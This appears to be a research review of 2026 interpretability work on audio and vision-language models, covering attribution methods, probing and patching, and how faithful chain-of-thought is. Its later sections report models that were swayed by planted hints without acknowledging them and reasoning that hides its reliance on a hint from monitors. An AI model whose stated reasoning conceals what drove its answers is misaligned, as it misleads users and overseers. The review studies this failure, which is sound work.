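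In the more accurate model, the top-scoring word was "I" in 36% to 46% of the cases that flipped, compared with 25% to 33% of all cases. The model seems to infer gender from the voice saying "I", much as a text translator infers it from the word "she". The highest-scoring frequencies were those of the first two formants, the resonances that distinguish vowels and also differ between male and female voices, rather than those of pitch (80 to 350 Hz). Pitch may still contribute, since nearly every successful mask covered part of its range.

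The researchers also replaced the encoder's output with zeros to measure the language prior. Without sound, this model's average preference for the masculine form was 0.74 to 0.81, which helps explain why masks flipped 52% to 67% of feminine words but only 19% to 25% of masculine ones. Hiding enough of any voice may return the model to its masculine default, so the flips are stronger evidence that the sound mattered than that these particular patches mattered. Hiding random patches of the same total size would show how much of the effect is specific to the chosen patches.

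### TRACE: which half second mattered?

A recording of a street scene has no transcript to divide it into words, so the experimenter has to divide it into fixed stretches of time. In *TRACE*, Morais, Kim and colleagues (2026) built 10-second scenes from isolated recordings of 74 kinds of sound, so they knew exactly when each sound occurred. They asked 7,000 yes/no questions about whether a sound was present, which sound came first, or how often one occurred.

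They divided each scene into 20 half-second windows and estimated a Shapley value for each, using silence as the baseline. The quantity they divided among the windows was the lead of "yes" over "no" in the model's logits. They then added up the positive values $e_t$ in the windows $G$ that contained the sounds in question, and compared their share of the total with their share of the time:

$$A = \frac{\sum_{t \in G} e_t}{\sum_t e_t} \qquad D = \frac{A}{|G|/20}$$

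If a bark fills 3 of the 20 windows and gets 27% of the attribution, $D$ is 0.27/0.15 = 1.8. The researchers call an answer grounded if $D$ is above 1. (They also calculated versions with negative and absolute values.)

Exact Shapley values would require $2^{20}$, or about a million, versions of each scene. Morais and colleagues instead muted the windows one at a time in a random order and then restored them, which takes 41 runs of the model. Their limit of 200 runs per question allowed just under five such orders.

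Using only five orders makes the values noisy, and counting only positive values turns some of that noise into apparent evidence. Suppose muting a window raises the lead by 1 in half of all orders and lowers it by 1 in the other half. Its true value is then zero, but the average over five orders can't be zero, because five is odd. The positive part of that average is about 0.19 on average, compared with 0.03 for 200 orders. Across many irrelevant windows, this error pulls $A$ towards the sound's share of the time and makes different models look more alike. Morais and colleagues therefore draw conclusions only from averages over thousands of questions, and do not interpret differences in $A$ of less than about 0.05 between models.

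| Model | Accuracy, original scenes | Grounded, all questions | Grounded, wrong answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Audio Flamingo Next | 55.0% | 73.1% | 71.2% |
| Audio Flamingo 3 | 63.0% | 71.6% | 66.6% |
| Qwen2.5-Omni-7B | 67.8% | 73.1% | 72.2% |
| Kimi-Audio-7B | 69.3% | 69.1% | 67.2% |
| Qwen3-Omni-30B | 78.4% | 72.4% | 72.5% |

The researchers conclude that the models usually find the right sound and then misinterpret it. On average, the models do respond more to the relevant moments than to others. But the criterion for being grounded is easy to meet. A random map would meet it roughly half the time, and wrong answers meet it almost as often as answers in general. The average $A$ ranged only from 0.259 to 0.306 across models, a difference too small to interpret by the paper's own rule, so the models may differ in grounding more than this test can detect.

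The paper reports that the relevant sound pushed a model towards the wrong answer in 24% to 39% of cases, but this figure is also unclear, because the main text measures the sign of a value relative to the model's answer and the appendix measures it relative to "yes". Counting questions are a further problem because muting a sound can change the correct answer. If a dog barks three times and one bark is muted, the correct answer to "Does the dog bark exactly three times?" changes from yes to no.

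TRACE's edited scenes give clearer evidence because they don't depend on Shapley values. When the researchers added, removed or moved sounds so that the correct answer changed, Qwen3-Omni changed its answer 45.9% of the time and Audio Flamingo Next only 22.8%. Edits that should have made no difference, such as a new background, changed 9% to 20% of answers.

### Hearing a tone of voice and using it

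Researchers have to look inside a model to find out why its answer doesn't match the sound. "You're coming" can be a statement or a question, depending on how the speaker's pitch changes. A model that calls the question a statement may have lost the pitch in its audio encoder, misinterpreted it, or interpreted it correctly but not used it in the answer.

In *Represented but Ignored*, Peng and Nuchged (2026) tried to separate these cases in four audio models. They used recordings of the same or nearly the same words spoken in different tones, with questions and statements from the IViE collection and emotions from CREMA-D and VESUS. They trained probes on the audio encoder to check whether it preserved the tone, then applied the logit lens at the answer position to check whether the language model represented it.

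To measure the model's use of sound, one study compared how often it recognised a tone from the transcript alone, from the recording, and from the transcript with the tone stated in words.

$$\text{recovery} = \frac{\text{recording} - \text{transcript}}{\text{transcript with cue} - \text{transcript}}$$

If those rates were 0.40 for the recording, 0.20 for the transcript and 0.80 with the cue, recovery would be 0.20/0.60, or 33%.

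| Model | Question or statement (IViE) | Emotion (CREMA-D) | Emotion (VESUS) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Omni-7B | 36% | 48% | 24% |
| Phi-4-multimodal | 31% | 23% | 16% |
| Audio Flamingo 3 | 30% | 92% | 43% |
| DeSTA2.5-Audio | 0% | (in its training data) | 59% |

In seven of the eleven cases, the model represented the tone but made limited use of it. DeSTA2.5's internal vectors separated questions from statements perfectly, yet its output was "statement" for every recording. In Phi-4's two emotion results, the problem arose earlier, when the encoder passed on too little information about emotion.

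However, "ignored" may be the wrong word. The lens score is an AUC, which depends only on how the recordings rank. Suppose the lead of "question" over "statement" is −2 for every question and −5 for every statement. The ranking is perfect, but the model always answers "statement" because a constant bias toward that answer outweighs the tone's effect on the output. For DeSTA2.5 on VESUS, the lens worked best at the last of the language model's 32 layers, so no later layer could have ignored the information.

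The interventions fit this explanation. Peng and Nuchged took the average difference between the model's vectors for two tones and added a multiple of it at the answer position. This raised the share of angry CREMA-D recordings that Qwen2.5-Omni classified as angry from 37% to 100%. But a large enough multiple also made the model classify some neutral recordings as angry. In the example above, adding 3 to every lead would make every answer correct, while adding 6 would change every answer to "question".

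Activation patching between recordings with opposite tones shifted the answers in the expected direction in all 16 VESUS tests. The researchers also adjusted only 33 to 102 sparse autoencoder (SAE) features per case, and recognition of the target tone reached 99% or 100% in 17 of 18 cases. These experiments show that the vectors control the answer, but not that the model would have judged each recording correctly if it had relied more on the audio.

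*Uncovering Audio-Text Alignment in Large Audio-Language Models through Cross-Modal Concept Neurons* (2026) shows that changing a model's answer by shifting its neurons can provide little evidence about how it processes sound. Shifting selected neurons in a direction derived from text made Qwen2.5-Omni report "happy" for every silent recording, up from 20%. The best random set of neurons reached 45%.

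### When the text contradicts the sound

In *Text Dominance in Paralinguistic Conflict* (2026), a probe identified the speaker's gender from Qwen2-Audio's encoder with 100% accuracy. But an approximate form of patching put the text's contribution to the model's output at 3.29 and the sound's at 0.18, a ratio of about 18 to 1.

Cho, Yoo and colleagues (2026), in *Who Wins the Conflict?*, studied cases where speech and text state opposite facts. For example, a synthetic voice might say that closed stations appear in normal font while the text prompt says that open stations do. The model then has to choose "open" or "closed". Qwen2-Audio followed the text about 70% of the time when the text came second, but only 47% to 50% of the time when the speech came second, so it is partly biased towards whichever input came last. Ultravox followed the text 56% to 66% of the time in either order.

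The researchers used a form of integrated gradients to estimate which attention heads and neurons mattered for text and which for speech. They selected the top 20% for each modality in Qwen2-Audio and the top 10% in Ultravox, then replaced the activations of either the text set or the speech set with averages at the positions of that modality. The table shows how often each model then followed the speech.

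| What differs | Qwen2-Audio: intact / text set removed / speech set removed | Ultravox: intact / text set removed / speech set removed |
|---|---|---|
| Adjective | 0.33 / 0.82 / 0.13 | 0.37 / 0.92 / 0.04 |
| Negation | 0.40 / 0.67 / 0.45 | 0.22 / 0.81 / 0.06 |
| Number | 0.44 / 0.85 / 0.13 | 0.18 / 0.95 / 0.00 |
| Time | 0.37 / 0.79 / 0.16 | 0.36 / 0.93 / 0.01 |

This is good evidence that the models understood the speech even when they followed the text. Cho and colleagues also conclude that the text components suppress the speech, but the results would look the same if the text only outweighed it. If the speech adds 2 to the lead of "closed" over "open" and the text subtracts 3, the model answers "open". Removing the text then leaves "closed" ahead by 2, even though nothing had suppressed the speech. Showing suppression would require evidence that the speech contributes less when the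 text contradicts it than when the text is neutral.

The researchers also tried to strengthen the influence of the speech without deleting anything. They used back-patching, which saves the audio tokens' vectors from later layers and copies them into earlier layers in a second run. Averaged over eight languages, the share of answers that followed the speech rose from 0.30 to 0.46 in Qwen2-Audio and from 0.41 to 0.48 in Ultravox. The gains in English were smaller, at 0.10 and 0.03. With two options, a model that guessed would follow the speech half the time, so a move towards 0.5 could mean that the model balances speech and text better or that its answers are more random. Testing whether the patched model still answers correctly when speech and text agree can distinguish the two.

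### When the picture contradicts the sound

A model can guess the sound in a video from the images, such as barking from a dog, so it is easy to overestimate how much the model uses the audio. *Do Audio-Visual Large Language Models Really See and Hear?* (Selvakumar, Jayakumar and colleagues, 2026) tests for this with 500 video clips, half of which had their soundtracks replaced with ones from other clips. The study mainly tested Qwen2.5-Omni-3B, which takes video, sound and text, and used a language model to score its descriptions against captions written by people. Its descriptions of the sound scored 60% with the original soundtracks and 23% with the swapped ones.

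The researchers then applied the logit lens to the audio tokens and found words such as "drill", "horse" and "keyboard", sometimes in Chinese. Scoring these words instead of the written description gave 61.4%, so the model seems to identify many sounds that it never mentions. The two scores are not strictly comparable, though, because words counted towards the 61.4% if they appeared anywhere among many audio tokens, while the other score was based on a finished description.

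According to the paper's abstract, this information is in intermediate layers, but in its experiments readable words appeared mainly in the last five layers. In the larger Qwen3-Omni, *Can We Read the Mind of an Audio LLM?* (2026) found the clearest signal from the sound between 35% and 80% of the way through the network. The depth may depend on the model and on how researchers separate the sound's influence from the language prior.

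Selvakumar and colleagues next used attention knockout. As the model described the sound, they blocked attention from the words of its description to either the video or the audio tokens, in nine consecutive layers at a time. With the original soundtracks, blocking the audio tokens lowered the score by only about 10%, probably because the picture provided much of the same information. With swapped soundtracks, blocking the audio in the final layers lowered the score by up to about 50% of its value, and blocking the video there raised it by about 50%. This is causal evidence that the picture interferes with descriptions of the sound. However, if the score started near 23%, a 50% rise would bring it only to about 35%, so most of the loss would remain.

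The bias may come from the model's training on images. The researchers gave Qwen2.5-VL, a related model that cannot process audio, the same video and the preceding words of each description. For 66% of the words describing sounds, its top prediction was the word Qwen2.5-Omni had written. This figure overstates how much the sound descriptions depend on vision, because the preceding words can reveal what comes next, and in half of the clips the picture matched the sound.

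### Two accounts of the same model

Suharitdamrong, Awais and colleagues (2026), in *From Senses to Decisions*, reached a different conclusion about Qwen2.5-Omni-3B. They used multiple-choice questions about people speaking in videos, such as "Who speaks right before the notebook is opened?". Attention from the answer position to the video was low until layer 31 of 36, where it rose sharply. Most of that attention went to a few tokens that showed signs of being attention sinks.

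To test whether this late attention mattered, they blocked the text from reading the video and audio tokens from layer 31 onwards. Accuracy was 42.2% without the block and 42.5% with it. Deleting all the video and audio tokens after layer 26, and most of the question three layers later, changed accuracy on the six tasks they tested by no more than about one percentage point.

Knockouts in windows of seven layers showed that information moves from the video and audio tokens to the question in the middle layers, and then to the answer position. Zhang and colleagues found the same route for images. Answers to questions about what someone said relied on both sound and picture, while answers to questions about what someone did relied mostly on the picture. Blocking the exchange between audio and video tokens also hurt performance on tasks that required matching a voice to an event.

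Suharitdamrong and colleagues suggest that the late integration reported by Selvakumar and colleagues may actually be attention to sinks. That would explain the attention maps, but it doesn't easily explain why blocking the video changed the descriptions. The blocking could have changed them indirectly, since removing a sink shifts its attention to other tokens, possibly the audio ones. One way to test this would be to block only the video tokens that are not sinks, in the same late layers and on the same swapped clips.

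The task probably explains much of the difference, as it seems to for images. Models rely more on the route through the question when they answer multiple-choice questions about images, but they also take details directly from the image tokens when they write descriptions. *Direct or Mediated?* (2026) found the same pattern for sound alone. Blocking the answer from reading the audio tokens had a strong effect when audio models transcribed speech, but the route through the prompt mattered more when they answered questions.

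Listing the answer options in the prompt does not always remove the need for the last position to read the sound directly. In *AudioLens*, Yang, Ho and colleagues (2025) listed the options when they asked three audio models to name a speaker's gender, language or emotion, or the animal making a sound. Stopping only the last position from reading the sound still lowered accuracy in most cases.

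## Can image patches and words be ranked together when the model reasons at length?

A model that reasons before it answers can pass visual evidence to the answer through its own words, such as "badge" in the officer's-cap example from Yuan and colleagues. The cap ranked 164th of 176 image patches when the researchers counted only direct contributions to the answer, 51st when they followed the single strongest path through the model's words, and 2nd when they added up every path.

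Image tokens also rank low when a method ranks them together with the words of the question. In another example, a model correctly counted two dogs, but two existing attribution methods put no image patch among their ten highest-scoring tokens. Most of those tokens were option letters, punctuation and question words.

A low score for the image can be correct. If a response ends with "Final answer: B", the option letters in the question do affect the probability of "B". But a ranking with no patches in the top ten doesn't show where the model found the dogs. Yuan and colleagues designed VTRACE to deal with both problems.

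### Adding up the paths

VTRACE starts from an ordinary run of the model and estimates how much each token contributed directly to each later one. Let $f_i$ be the vector that token $i$ supplies through an attention head before the attention weight scales it. Tokens of the same modality may all supply some of the same vector, so VTRACE subtracts the modality's average and keeps the remainder, $\tilde f_i$. The direct contribution of token $i$ to token $j$ is

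$$W_{ij} = \frac{1}{L}\sum_{l=1}^{L}\frac{\max\!\big(0,\;\sum_h \alpha_{ji}^{l,h}\,\langle \tilde f_i^{\,l,h},\, \Delta_j^l\rangle\big)}{\|\Delta_j^l\|}$$

where $\alpha_{ji}$ is the attention weight that position $j$ gives to $i$, and $\Delta_j$ is everything attention adds at $j$ in that layer. A token scores high if its own part of the vector points the same way as the total.

VTRACE subtracts what the image patches have in common, which can remove real evidence. For example, if the question is whether a photo is black and white, every patch contains the answer.

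VTRACE then divides the matrix by its largest entry and sums over paths of every length, multiplying by a factor $g$ at each step:

$$R = gW + g^2W^2 + g^3W^3 + \dots = (I - gW)^{-1} - I$$

The sum is finite because every step leads to a later token, so no path can be longer than the sequence.

For example, a sequence might have three tokens: an image patch, a reasoning word and the answer. Suppose the direct contributions are 0.05 from patch to answer, 0.8 from patch to word, and 1.0 from word to answer, with $g = 0.5$. The direct path gives the patch 0.5 × 0.05 = 0.025, and the path through the word gives it (0.5 × 0.8) × (0.5 × 1.0) = 0.2. The patch's total is 0.225, and a method that counted only direct contributions would miss eight ninths of it. Yuan and colleagues use $g = 1$ by default, which doesn't penalise long paths, so the two paths would give 0.05 and 0.8.

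In the paper's measurements, the image received 0.7% of the answer's credit from direct contributions alone. Its share rose to 1.6% with paths of up to two steps, 6.2% with paths of up to eight, and 8.5% with all paths.

### Putting patches and words on one scale

Even 8.5% may understate the image's contribution, so VTRACE rescales the scores. It runs the model three more times, replacing the image tokens, the question's tokens or both with padding, and records how much the log-probability of the response drops each time. It uses these drops to calculate a two-player Shapley value for each modality. It then multiplies all the image scores by a single factor so that the image's share of the total credit matches its share of the Shapley values.

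Suppose the Shapley values are 3 for the image and 2 for the text, while the path scores sum to 1 for the image and 10 for the text. VTRACE multiplies the image scores by 15, which makes the totals 15 and 10. The order of the patches among themselves doesn't change. (If either Shapley value or either sum is zero or negative, VTRACE leaves the scores alone.)

Giving the image and the text equal total credit doesn't make one patch comparable with one word. If 176 patches share half the credit and 40 words share the other half, the average patch gets 0.28% and the average word gets 1.25%. Words will tend to rank higher because there are fewer of them. That ranking may be right, since neighbouring patches often contain the same evidence and any one of them may be dispensable. But we can't tell from the totals how many patches should count as much as one word.

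### How well the ranking does

Yuan and colleagues tested VTRACE mainly on Qwen3-VL-8B, using six sets of visual questions that include mathematical diagrams, university exam questions and puzzles. The model wrote one response to each question, including its reasoning and a final answer. The researchers then ran deletion and insertion tests on that response, blurring image patches and replacing words in the question with padding.

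When ranking patches and words together, VTRACE had an average insertion score 7.1% higher than the best rival's on each set (about 0.61 against 0.57) and a deletion score 18.0% lower (0.18 against 0.22). It also led when ranking only patches, by 6.8% on insertion and 9.3% on deletion. The advantage held for both right and wrong answers. However, with InternVL3.5-8B on one set, the rival FlashTrace had a slightly better joint deletion score (0.101 against 0.103).

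The researchers also removed one part of the method at a time:

| Version | Joint insertion (higher is better) | Joint deletion (lower is better) | Image-only insertion | Image-only deletion |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full VTRACE | 0.610 | 0.187 | 0.631 | 0.327 |
| Without subtracting averages | 0.599 | 0.200 | 0.625 | 0.340 |
| Without multi-step paths | 0.470 | 0.273 | 0.578 | 0.362 |
| Without rescaling | 0.602 | 0.200 | 0.631 | 0.327 |

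Nearly all of VTRACE's benefit comes from the multi-step paths. Without them, it does worse on joint insertion than plain attention rollout, which averages about 0.53 across the six sets. Rescaling adds only 0.008. Text crowding out the image is striking in the examples, but it lowers scores on these tests only slightly once a method counts all the paths.

Work on text-only models suggests the same thing. *Towards Long-Horizon Interpretability* (2026) introduced FlashTrace, which finds the generated words that received the most credit and traces that credit back a limited number of steps. Even one step improved its faithfulness scores. When Yuan and colleagues added their sum over paths to IFR, another existing method, its scores also improved.

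### The response stays the same while the photo changes

All these tests hold the response fixed. The researchers hide part of the photo, but the model still receives the reasoning it wrote when it could see everything. These invented figures show how much that can matter:

| | Photo intact | Cap hidden |
|---|---|---|
| Probability of "officer" after the original reasoning | 0.95 | 0.93 |
| Share of newly written responses that conclude "officer" | 0.95 | 0.30 |

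If the original reasoning is kept, the word "badge" still supports "officer", so hiding the cap hardly affects the conclusion. If the model has to reason again without the cap, it may never write "badge". The tests can still detect the cap's effect because they score the whole response, and "badge" itself becomes less probable when the cap is hidden. They measure how much the photo supports the words in that response. A user who wants to know what the model would have concluded without the cap needs the second row.

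VTRACE's matrix has a related gap. It records what attention brings to the position of "badge" once that word is in the sequence, but the evidence that led the model to choose "badge" acted one position earlier. The matrix has no entry for the step from that choice to the next input, because it isn't an attention step.

The path weights aren't measured effects either. A weight of 0.8 from a patch to a word means that the patch's vector pointed in much the same direction as what attention added at that word. Nobody changed the patch to see whether the word changed, and the matrix leaves out the feed-forward units. Long responses also contain a huge number of paths. If a patch and an answer are 500 words apart and every weight is 0.01, the direct path contributes 0.01 and all the paths together contribute about 1.4 (with $g = 1$). If every patch gained equally, the ranking would stay the same,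 but the size of a score would depend more on the length of the response than on the photo.

Models differ in whether their answers depend on the written reasoning. Sánchez Villegas, Lewis-Lim and colleagues (2026), in *Reasoning Dynamics and the Limits of Monitoring Modality Reliance in Vision-Language Models*, cut off the reasoning of VLMs at different points and asked for an answer each time. On mathematical diagrams, models trained to reason became steadily more accurate with more of their reasoning, while the accuracy of models trained only to follow instructions hardly changed. Many of the 18 models favoured their final answer before the reasoning began or within its first few steps. In such cases, a path through a late reasoning word is unlikely to be an important cause of the answer, however high the path's weight.

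The method also overlaps somewhat with its test, because the rescaling step measures how far the response's probability falls without the image or the question, and the evaluation measures drops in the same probability. Both replace words with padding, though the evaluation blurs the image instead of padding it. VTRACE therefore uses information about the test that the other methods don't. But rescaling adds so little to the scores that the overlap can't explain most of VTRACE's lead.

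Another way to score long responses is to start from a measured change and divide it up. Liang, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *DeltaTrace*, do this for text-only models. They run the model on the original text and again with the chosen words masked, keeping the response fixed. They then work backwards through the network, using the slope between the two runs at each operation instead of the ordinary gradient. If an operation squares its input and the input rises from 1 to 3, the gradient at 3 is 6, which predicts a change of 12. The slope between the two points is 4, which gives the true change of 8. The resulting scores $A_i$ therefore add up to the measured difference in the response's log-probability:

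$$\sum_i A_i = \log p(\text{response} \mid \text{original}) - \log p(\text{response} \mid \text{masked})$$

DeltaTrace's attribution scores can be negative, which indicates that a word opposed the response. VTRACE sets negative contributions to zero, so it couldn't show that a misleading caption counteracts the photo. On Qwen3-8B, DeltaTrace had the best deletion score on 10 of 13 text tasks, and FlashTrace had the best on the other three. DeltaTrace's attributions depend on what replaces the masked words and on a convention that splits interactions equally.

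### Is the written reasoning true of the picture?

If visual evidence reaches the answer through the model's written reasoning, a user might read that reasoning instead of computing an attribution. This works only if the reasoning describes the picture correctly and includes the evidence that affected the answer.

In *SPD-Faith Bench*, Lv, Feng and colleagues (2026) tested how accurately VLMs' reasoning describes images. They made 3,000 pairs of photos that differ in an object's colour, position or presence, and asked 12 VLMs to compare them. On pairs with two to five differences, GLM-4.5V detected a difference in 92.5% of cases, but its reasoning scored 58.3% for agreement with the real differences. The other models' reasoning scored between 23.4% and 44.8%.

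Lv and colleagues describe this as "seeing but lying", which is too strong. Noticing that two photos differ is much easier than identifying up to five differences. GLM-4.5V scored 69.6% when asked to name the kinds of object that had changed, so much of the gap may come from differences it failed to detect. The benchmark also compares the reasoning with the photos, not with whatever influenced the answer. A model that misread a photo would therefore score badly even if its reasoning accurately reflected that misreading.

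Contradictions are easier to interpret because at least one of the answers must be wrong, however fluent the reasoning behind it. The researchers asked models whether two photos were the same and, separately, whether they were different. GPT-4o gave incompatible answers for 5.0% of easy pairs and 22.8% of hard ones, and Claude Haiku 4.5 did so for 16.5% and 37.5%. Difficulty alone doesn't explain the contradictions, because several open models contradicted themselves less on the hard pairs, including InternVL2.5-8B, whose rate fell from 32.5% to 12.5%.

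### Does it name the evidence that mattered?

Testing this requires changing the evidence. *Counterfactual Tests for Measuring Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness in Visual Language Models* (2026) used an image editor to remove one object from the photo in each of about 5,300 test items, based on about 3,400 different photos. For eight VLMs, it measured how far the answer probabilities shifted and whether the model's explanation mentioned the object. Faithful explanations would mention an object more often when removing it had a large effect.

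The shift and a mention were correlated, but only slightly. For reasoning written before the answer, the average correlation was 0.200 on one dataset and 0.129 on the other. For explanations written after the answer, it was 0.303 and 0.264.

A control experiment suggests that noise may explain why the correlation is lower for reasoning than for explanations given after the answer. For 500 items, the editor redrew the photo without removing anything. When Qwen3.5-9B answered first, this shifted its probabilities by 0.035 on average, compared with 0.096 when the object was removed. When it reasoned first, the shifts were 0.079 and 0.138. More than half of the shift in the reasoning condition may therefore be unrelated to the object's removal, perhaps because tiny changes in a photo change the reasoning. This noise would lower the correlation even if the reasoning were as faithful as the later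 explanations. Both correlations are still low, so whether the model mentions an object is only weak evidence of whether that object affected its answer.

An explanation can also name one influence and omit another. In *Beyond What They Say*, Rahimiakbar, Baghal Asl and colleagues (2026) asked Qwen2.5-VL-7B about the colours of polygons in 50 scenes that it had answered correctly without hints. They then added marks to the image that endorsed a wrong answer. The model chose that answer in 44 scenes, and in 40 of these it never mentioned the marks. When they added a text hint for the same wrong answer, the model chose it in 49 scenes and mentioned at least one hint in all but 6 of them.

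The explanations in the second case look more open but are misleading about the modality. Of the 49, 35 named only the text hint, 3 named only the marks and 5 named both. A reader would usually blame the text, although the marks alone had been enough in 44 scenes. Since either hint may be enough, these counts can't show which one the model used.

Asking the model to list its visual evidence and acknowledge any hints didn't reduce its wrong answers. On 40 of the scenes, the number of wrong answers stayed at 39, while the number of wrong answers with no acknowledgement fell from 6 to 0. Three of the four models in the study both followed the hints more and acknowledged them more often when the text was added.

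### Does a correct observation support the right answer?

Some models look at crops of the image for evidence while they reason. *Visual Evidence Under Cross-Examination* (2026) tests whether what a model sees in a crop affects the answer it supports. In one photo, a boy holds a blue umbrella and a woman holds a red one. A crop of the red umbrella should make "red" more likely if the question is about the woman's umbrella, but not if it is about the boy's.

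The test first measures how much valid evidence raises the probability of the right answer. It then changes the question and the evidence together to support a different answer, and measures how much that answer's probability rises. If a view of the boy's umbrella raises the probability of "blue" by 0.30, and a view of the woman's umbrella raises the probability of "red" by 0.15 when the question is about her, the transfer score for that case is 0.15/0.30 = 0.5.

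Four released VLMs that reason with image regions had average scores between 0.41 and 0.50. These averages cover only the roughly half of eligible cases where the original evidence had helped by more than one percentage point. Changing the question can itself alter the answer, so the score doesn't measure the observation's effect alone.

High accuracy didn't guarantee a high transfer score. The paper also compared several ways of combining the same observations with Qwen2.5-VL-7B's answer probabilities. The most accurate was right 84.6% of the time but had a transfer score of 0.072, because most of the effect stayed with the original answer. The paper's own method, RIVET, was right 83.3% of the time and scored 0.651. A correct observation can therefore precede a correct answer even if the observation pushed towards a different one.

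### Reading the reasoning as an explanation

Longer reasoning can make the source of an answer harder to identify. Sánchez Villegas and colleagues used mathematical problems in which the image contained the whole question, and added a misleading text hint, such as a claim that a Stanford professor had indicated the answer. Another model then read the reasoning and judged whether the image or the text had mainly driven the answer. It was more accurate for instruction-tuned models, whose short reasoning often visibly contradicted the image. Models trained to reason worked the hint into long, coherent arguments that seemed to be based on the image. They also mentioned the hint more often, which made their reliance on it easier to detect for a monitor that knew to look for a hint, but a user reading an ordinary response usually doesn't know to look for one.

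Written reasoning is best treated as a list of things to test. If it mentions a badge, the user can hide the badge, have the model reason from the beginning several times, and compare the answers with those it gives when a different region of the same size is hidden. EAGLE's measure of reliance on the image can help the user choose which words to check. The user should also remove any text that suggests an answer, and use VTRACE or a similar method to look for influential patches that the reasoning never mentions. VTRACE may miss some of these because it traces evidence partly through the model's own words. In one of Yuan and colleagues' examples, a question about snooker balls, VTRACE highlighted the player and the edge of the table as well as the balls. Its scores matched the measured effects of blurring each patch less closely than a rival method's did.
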